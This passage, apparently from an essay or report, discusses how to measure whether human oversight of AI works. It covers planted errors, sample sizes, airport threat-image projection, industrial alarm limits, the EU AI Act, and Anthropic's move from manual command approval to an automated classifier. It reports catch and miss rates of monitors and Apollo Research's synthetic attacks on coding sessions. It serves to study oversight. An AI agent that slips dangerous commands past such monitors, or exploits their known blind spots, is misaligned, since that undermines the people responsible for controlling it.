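In Anthropic's study, the testers stopped only six of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, they would be expected to stop about 16. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) names the convergence of human and AI errors in medicine as a subject for future research.

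A company can avoid the assumption by planting dangers both before the detector and in work that might bypass it, and counting how many the control stops in the end. It would then need the separate rates only to find out which step is failing.

### A test programme

The programme should begin before launch with a baseline that compares the AI alone, a person alone, and the two together on the same items. If the company then introduces the control in a randomly chosen half of its teams, the other half will show what would have happened without it.

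A baseline from fresh reviewers does not predict how they will perform later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on AI assistance that gives direct answers. People relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure and monitoring overreliance after launch. His article gives no figures, but the recommendation is sound, and the company could follow it by repeating the baseline test after one month and after six months.

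After launch, the company would monitor several measures and act when any of them crosses a limit. The limits here are only examples.

| Measure | Source | Limit that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted errors in the normal queue | Below 60% |
| Bypassed work | Comparison of the control's records with all work done | Above 10% |
| False alarm rate | Independent judgement of a sample of refusals and approvals | Above 10% |
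| Workload and distress | Confidential survey every three months | Lasting rise from baseline |
| Unreported incidents | Independent search twice a year | More than half of those found |

The company should set the limits before it sees any results, because managers who have paid for a control will be tempted to explain away bad results. It should also decide in advance what it will do if each limit is breached. If the catch rate is low, it might restrict the AI to reversible actions while it redesigns the reviewer's job, and after a second failure it might stop using the AI for that task. The limit on distress should apply even when the catch rate is excellent, because making reviewers ill is itself a harm.

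The programme needs a limit on the overall share of dangers stopped, as well as separate limits for bypassed work, catch rate and reporting. With a detector that flags 90% of dangers, a control exactly at those three separate limits would stop only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 of them, which is again about 24%.

### How many errors to plant

The number of planted errors depends on how precisely the company wants to know the catch rate. For a rate p and a margin of error E, with 95% confidence, it needs about

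n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

If the catch rate is around 80%, the company needs 62 planted errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points and 246 to estimate it to within 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, it needs about 82 planted errors in each of the two periods it compares.

These numbers assume that each result is independent. If each reviewer gets ten planted errors, and some reviewers are much better than others, the sample contains less information than the same number of independent results would. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, the company would need about 118 planted errors instead of 62.

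Planting errors at a realistic rate makes the test slow. If ten reviewers each handle 100 items a day and one item in 1,000 has a planted error, collecting the smaller sample takes 62 working days and the larger one about a year. Planting errors in one item in 100 would shorten the smaller test to just over six days. But if real dangers occur once in 1,000 items, reviewers would then see apparent dangers 11 times as often, and people tend to catch more of what they see often. A reasonable compromise is to plant errors rarely all year and combine the results, then briefly use a higher rate with a few reviewers to measure how much it inflates their scores.

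Planted errors must also be harmless if reviewers miss them, as they were in Anthropic's study. A company would have to keep these errors out of its training data and incident statistics.

### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have long planted errors in ordinary work. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was a false threat. If it was, she examines the bag again without the inserted image.

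In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how reliable the scores were, meaning how much of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and how much was chance. They repeatedly split each screener's results in half at random and checked how well the two halves agreed. To predict the reliability of a longer test, they used the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r₁ is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is:

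r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

The predictions matched the data closely. About 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals. Reaching 0.8 took 159 false threats per screener in the first six months and 324 in the last six months, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many.

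The test's reliability fell because average scores rose. When most screeners catch nearly everything, their scores barely differ, so the airport would have had to replace its easiest images with harder ones to keep the test reliable.

Buser and colleagues then checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these. A screener whose score on false threats was one standard deviation better had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item, which corresponds to a catch rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%. The scores are therefore somewhat informative about real performance, though an earlier study by other researchers found such a link in only one of two data sets.

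The scores were also too high. Screeners caught a larger share of false threats than of the items in covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would stop 90% of real bombs. One reason may be that some false threats look artificial, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 such images. About one image in six had a visible flaw, but they estimate that removing the flaws would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

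A more serious weakness is that the airport's system could not measure a false alarm rate, because it could not separate false alarms from justified rejections of bags, such as those containing too much liquid. A screener could therefore improve her score by becoming more suspicious of every bag. Some airports instead insert images of whole bags, which lets them include harmless ones and measure both missed threats and false alarms.

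The method can also reveal overload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of false-threat data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high, a decline that an annual average would have hidden.

The airport results support using planted errors in AI oversight to compare designs and follow trends, but not to state how many real dangers people will stop. The planted errors also have to be varied. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of representative threats. A company that plants only commands that delete files will learn little about whether its reviewers would notice a leaked password.

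### Alarm limits in industrial plants

Oil refineries and chemical plants directly limit the demand on operators. In 1994, an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009.

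Both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running, and about two as the most an operator can manage. When something goes wrong, more than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood. Under ISA-18.2, floods should occupy less than 1% of ten-minute periods.

Engineers can check these limits from ordinary logs, and telling operators to concentrate harder does not bring a plant back within them. ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so engineers must justify each alarm or remove it. By that definition, a system should not prompt people to approve routine, harmless commands.

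But the limits are based largely on industry experience and expert judgement, and meeting them does not prove that operators respond correctly. A plant can get below the limit by silencing needed alarms. Averages can also mislead, because 144 alarms in a day average one every ten minutes even if they all arrive within an hour.

The control-room numbers do not transfer directly to AI. A developer told Salerno and colleagues that he had to click something every ten seconds, which is 60 times the acceptable rate for a control room, but reading most commands takes less time than diagnosing a fault in a refinery. A software company would have to find its own limit by measuring catch rates at several queue lengths. It could still copy the practice of setting a limit and treating a breach as a fault in the system.

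### The cost of review

The clearest measure of review burden is the share of cases a person must examine to reach a fixed level of reliability. For example, if a company wants to stop 90% of dangerous actions and its detector ranks actions by risk, the burden is the share of actions a person must review, starting with the riskiest, to reach that 90%.

| Share of actions sent to a reviewer, riskiest first | Share of all dangers they contain |
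|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

A perfect reviewer would need to see 10% of actions. One who catches 95% of the dangerous actions she sees would need to see nearly 20%, and one who catches 90% would need to see all of them. One who catches only 80% would miss the target even if she reviewed every action. With 10,000 actions a day and 30 seconds for each review, the first three cases would take roughly one, two and ten full-time reviewers. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that reviewers do not get worse as their queue grows.

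This measure can change which AI system looks better. Suppose one system makes mistakes in 2% of cases, but 80% of those mistakes fall in the 5% of cases that a detector ranks as riskiest. Another system makes mistakes in only 1% of cases, but they are scattered at random. A reviewer who catches every mistake in the cases they check could bring the first system's error rate down to 0.5% by checking at most 5% of its output, but would have to check half of the second system's output to reach the same rate. The more accurate system would therefore need at least ten times as much review.

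### How measurement goes wrong

Reviewers can learn to recognise planted errors. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, staff replaced at least 10% of the false threat images each year, and catch rates rose over the four years. The data cannot show whether the screeners became more skilled or remembered the images. A company can check whether its own reviewers are remembering items by comparing catch rates for new planted errors with those for old ones. It should retire any item that nearly everyone catches and base new ones on recent incidents.

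Reviewers also behave differently when their scores affect their jobs. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Such consequences are unfair when samples are small, because scores vary by chance. If 100 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 80% and each faces 100 planted errors, about nine of them will score below 75%. A penalty for misses also gives people a reason to refuse more harmless items, which raises their scores without improving their ability to spot danger. Worse, it discourages them from admitting mistakes. It is better to give reviewers their individual results as private feedback and use team results to assess the job itself.

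Testing adds to the burden it is supposed to measure. If each false threat took 20 seconds, the airport's 1.2 million would have taken about 6,700 hours, or a little over two hours per screener per year. That is a modest burden, but it would be much heavier for content moderators if the planted items were scenes of abuse. Their employer could avoid exposing them to extra violence by using ordinary queue items on which experts have already agreed.

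### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medicine. Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, remain alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and intervene or override it.

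Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

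Neither article applies yet. Dennstädt and colleagues expected the duties to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a related duty on companies, which previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy and now need only support its development.

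The articles require the conditions for good oversight more clearly than they require proof that it works. A provider must assess in its technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs, and a regulator could ask whether oversight is "effective". But neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anybody to plant errors, measure bypassed work or survey reviewers. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor with the power to override an AI system and keep perfect logs without ever learning that the doctor misses most of the system's errors.

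The European Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply both articles in practice, which could narrow this gap. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of that category, so a company cannot use one to avoid the rules.

### Human limits in company safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can easily overstate what people contribute if it lists "human review" as a safeguard without a figure for how often the review works. A simple test is to replace the phrase with a number. If a safety case requires 95% of dangerous actions to be stopped, and the automated check stops 89%, reviewers have to catch more than half of what the check misses, but testers in Anthropic's study caught 5%.

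Anthropic's published argument for the automated check has the same purpose as a safety case, though Anthropic does not call it one. The argument accounts for some human limits by including the testers' low and falling catch rate. But Anthropic still leaves some work to people, and it gives no catch rate for the manual approvals that follow repeated blocks or for the personal review it recommends for high-stakes changes. People may catch more in these reviews because they are rarer and the stakes are more obvious, but a safety case that relied on them would need evidence.

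### Replacing routine approvals with automated checks

Anthropic responds to weak human review by no longer asking people to approve routine actions. It argues mainly that an automated classifier stopped far more of the same dangerous commands than people did, and performed equally well regardless of session length. An agent checked by the classifier would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions as one with manual approval to cancel out this advantage.

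Outside tests give some further support. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

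A classifier also misses some dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison points out that 11% of those in the main study would still have got through. Results on other tests are much less favourable. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that five automated approvers that judged only text left 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks harmed. The figure was 19.7% with no approval and 6.7% with the paper's own approver, which also considers a command's effects.

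An automated check can also make the remaining human work harder, because it leaves people with unusual cases and less practice in judging them, much as Bainbridge described in industrial plants. And when one company's classifier guards millions of sessions, a single blind spot affects all of them, whereas careless users fail in different ways. These are good reasons to limit what an agent can reach and to keep testing the classifier, but not to bring back approval of every command, which did far worse on the same dangers.

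### Redesigning the work around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues want to make people better at oversight instead of removing them from most of it. Like Bainbridge, they argue that overseeing automation weakens the skills needed to oversee it. An agent's user also has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish her own task.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in pauses at important moments and design interfaces that help a person catch up on what the agent has done. They say employers should train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention fades, and give them regular practice in the underlying skill. They also warn that, because developers often train models on human feedback, careless approvals could teach the next model that bad actions are acceptable.

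The case for this approach is strongest where no classifier can replace human judgement, such as when deciding whether a design serves its purpose or an exception is fair. The approach also counts the overseer's exhaustion as a problem in itself, which an argument based only on catch rates may not.

Sensible designs often disappoint. In the experiments described earlier, making people judge before seeing the AI's answer did not reliably reduce overreliance, and a better interface increased confidence without improving accuracy. People also try to avoid added pauses, so a redesign could raise the catch rate on reviewed work while leading people to route more work around the control. A team should compare overall protection before and after the change.

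Some oversight may also be impossible to fix by redesign. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other failures, oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. If hundreds of agents exchange messages every second, a person can't follow them under any rotation schedule.

### Refusing to rely on oversight until it works

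Ben Green took a stricter position in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. In his view, requiring oversight can therefore do more harm than good, because it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame. He proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it plans. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could go ahead.

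The burden of proof should fall on the organisation that wants to use the system, because it can run the tests and the people the system may harm usually cannot. The tests can also be small, since 62 well-chosen planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who misses most of them.

A test before launch cannot show what months of routine will do to reviewers, so the rule, strictly applied, would require evidence that only use can provide. Delay also harms people when the existing process is bad. If an AI system with weak oversight would still find more cancers than doctors do now, patients could die while hospitals wait for proof that the oversight works. An agency could also misuse the argument by dropping its ineffective reviewers and keeping the algorithm. Green's proposal does not permit this, because it requires a separate justification for the algorithm, but Robodebt shows how tempting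 such a move can be.

An organisation can start by limiting the system to actions that are easy to reverse and measuring its reviewers' performance as their habits form. It can then allow more consequential actions only while the overall share of dangerous actions stopped stays above the required minimum. Until it has those measurements, it should judge the system as if nobody were reviewing it, and should not use a system that would be too dangerous without a reviewer.
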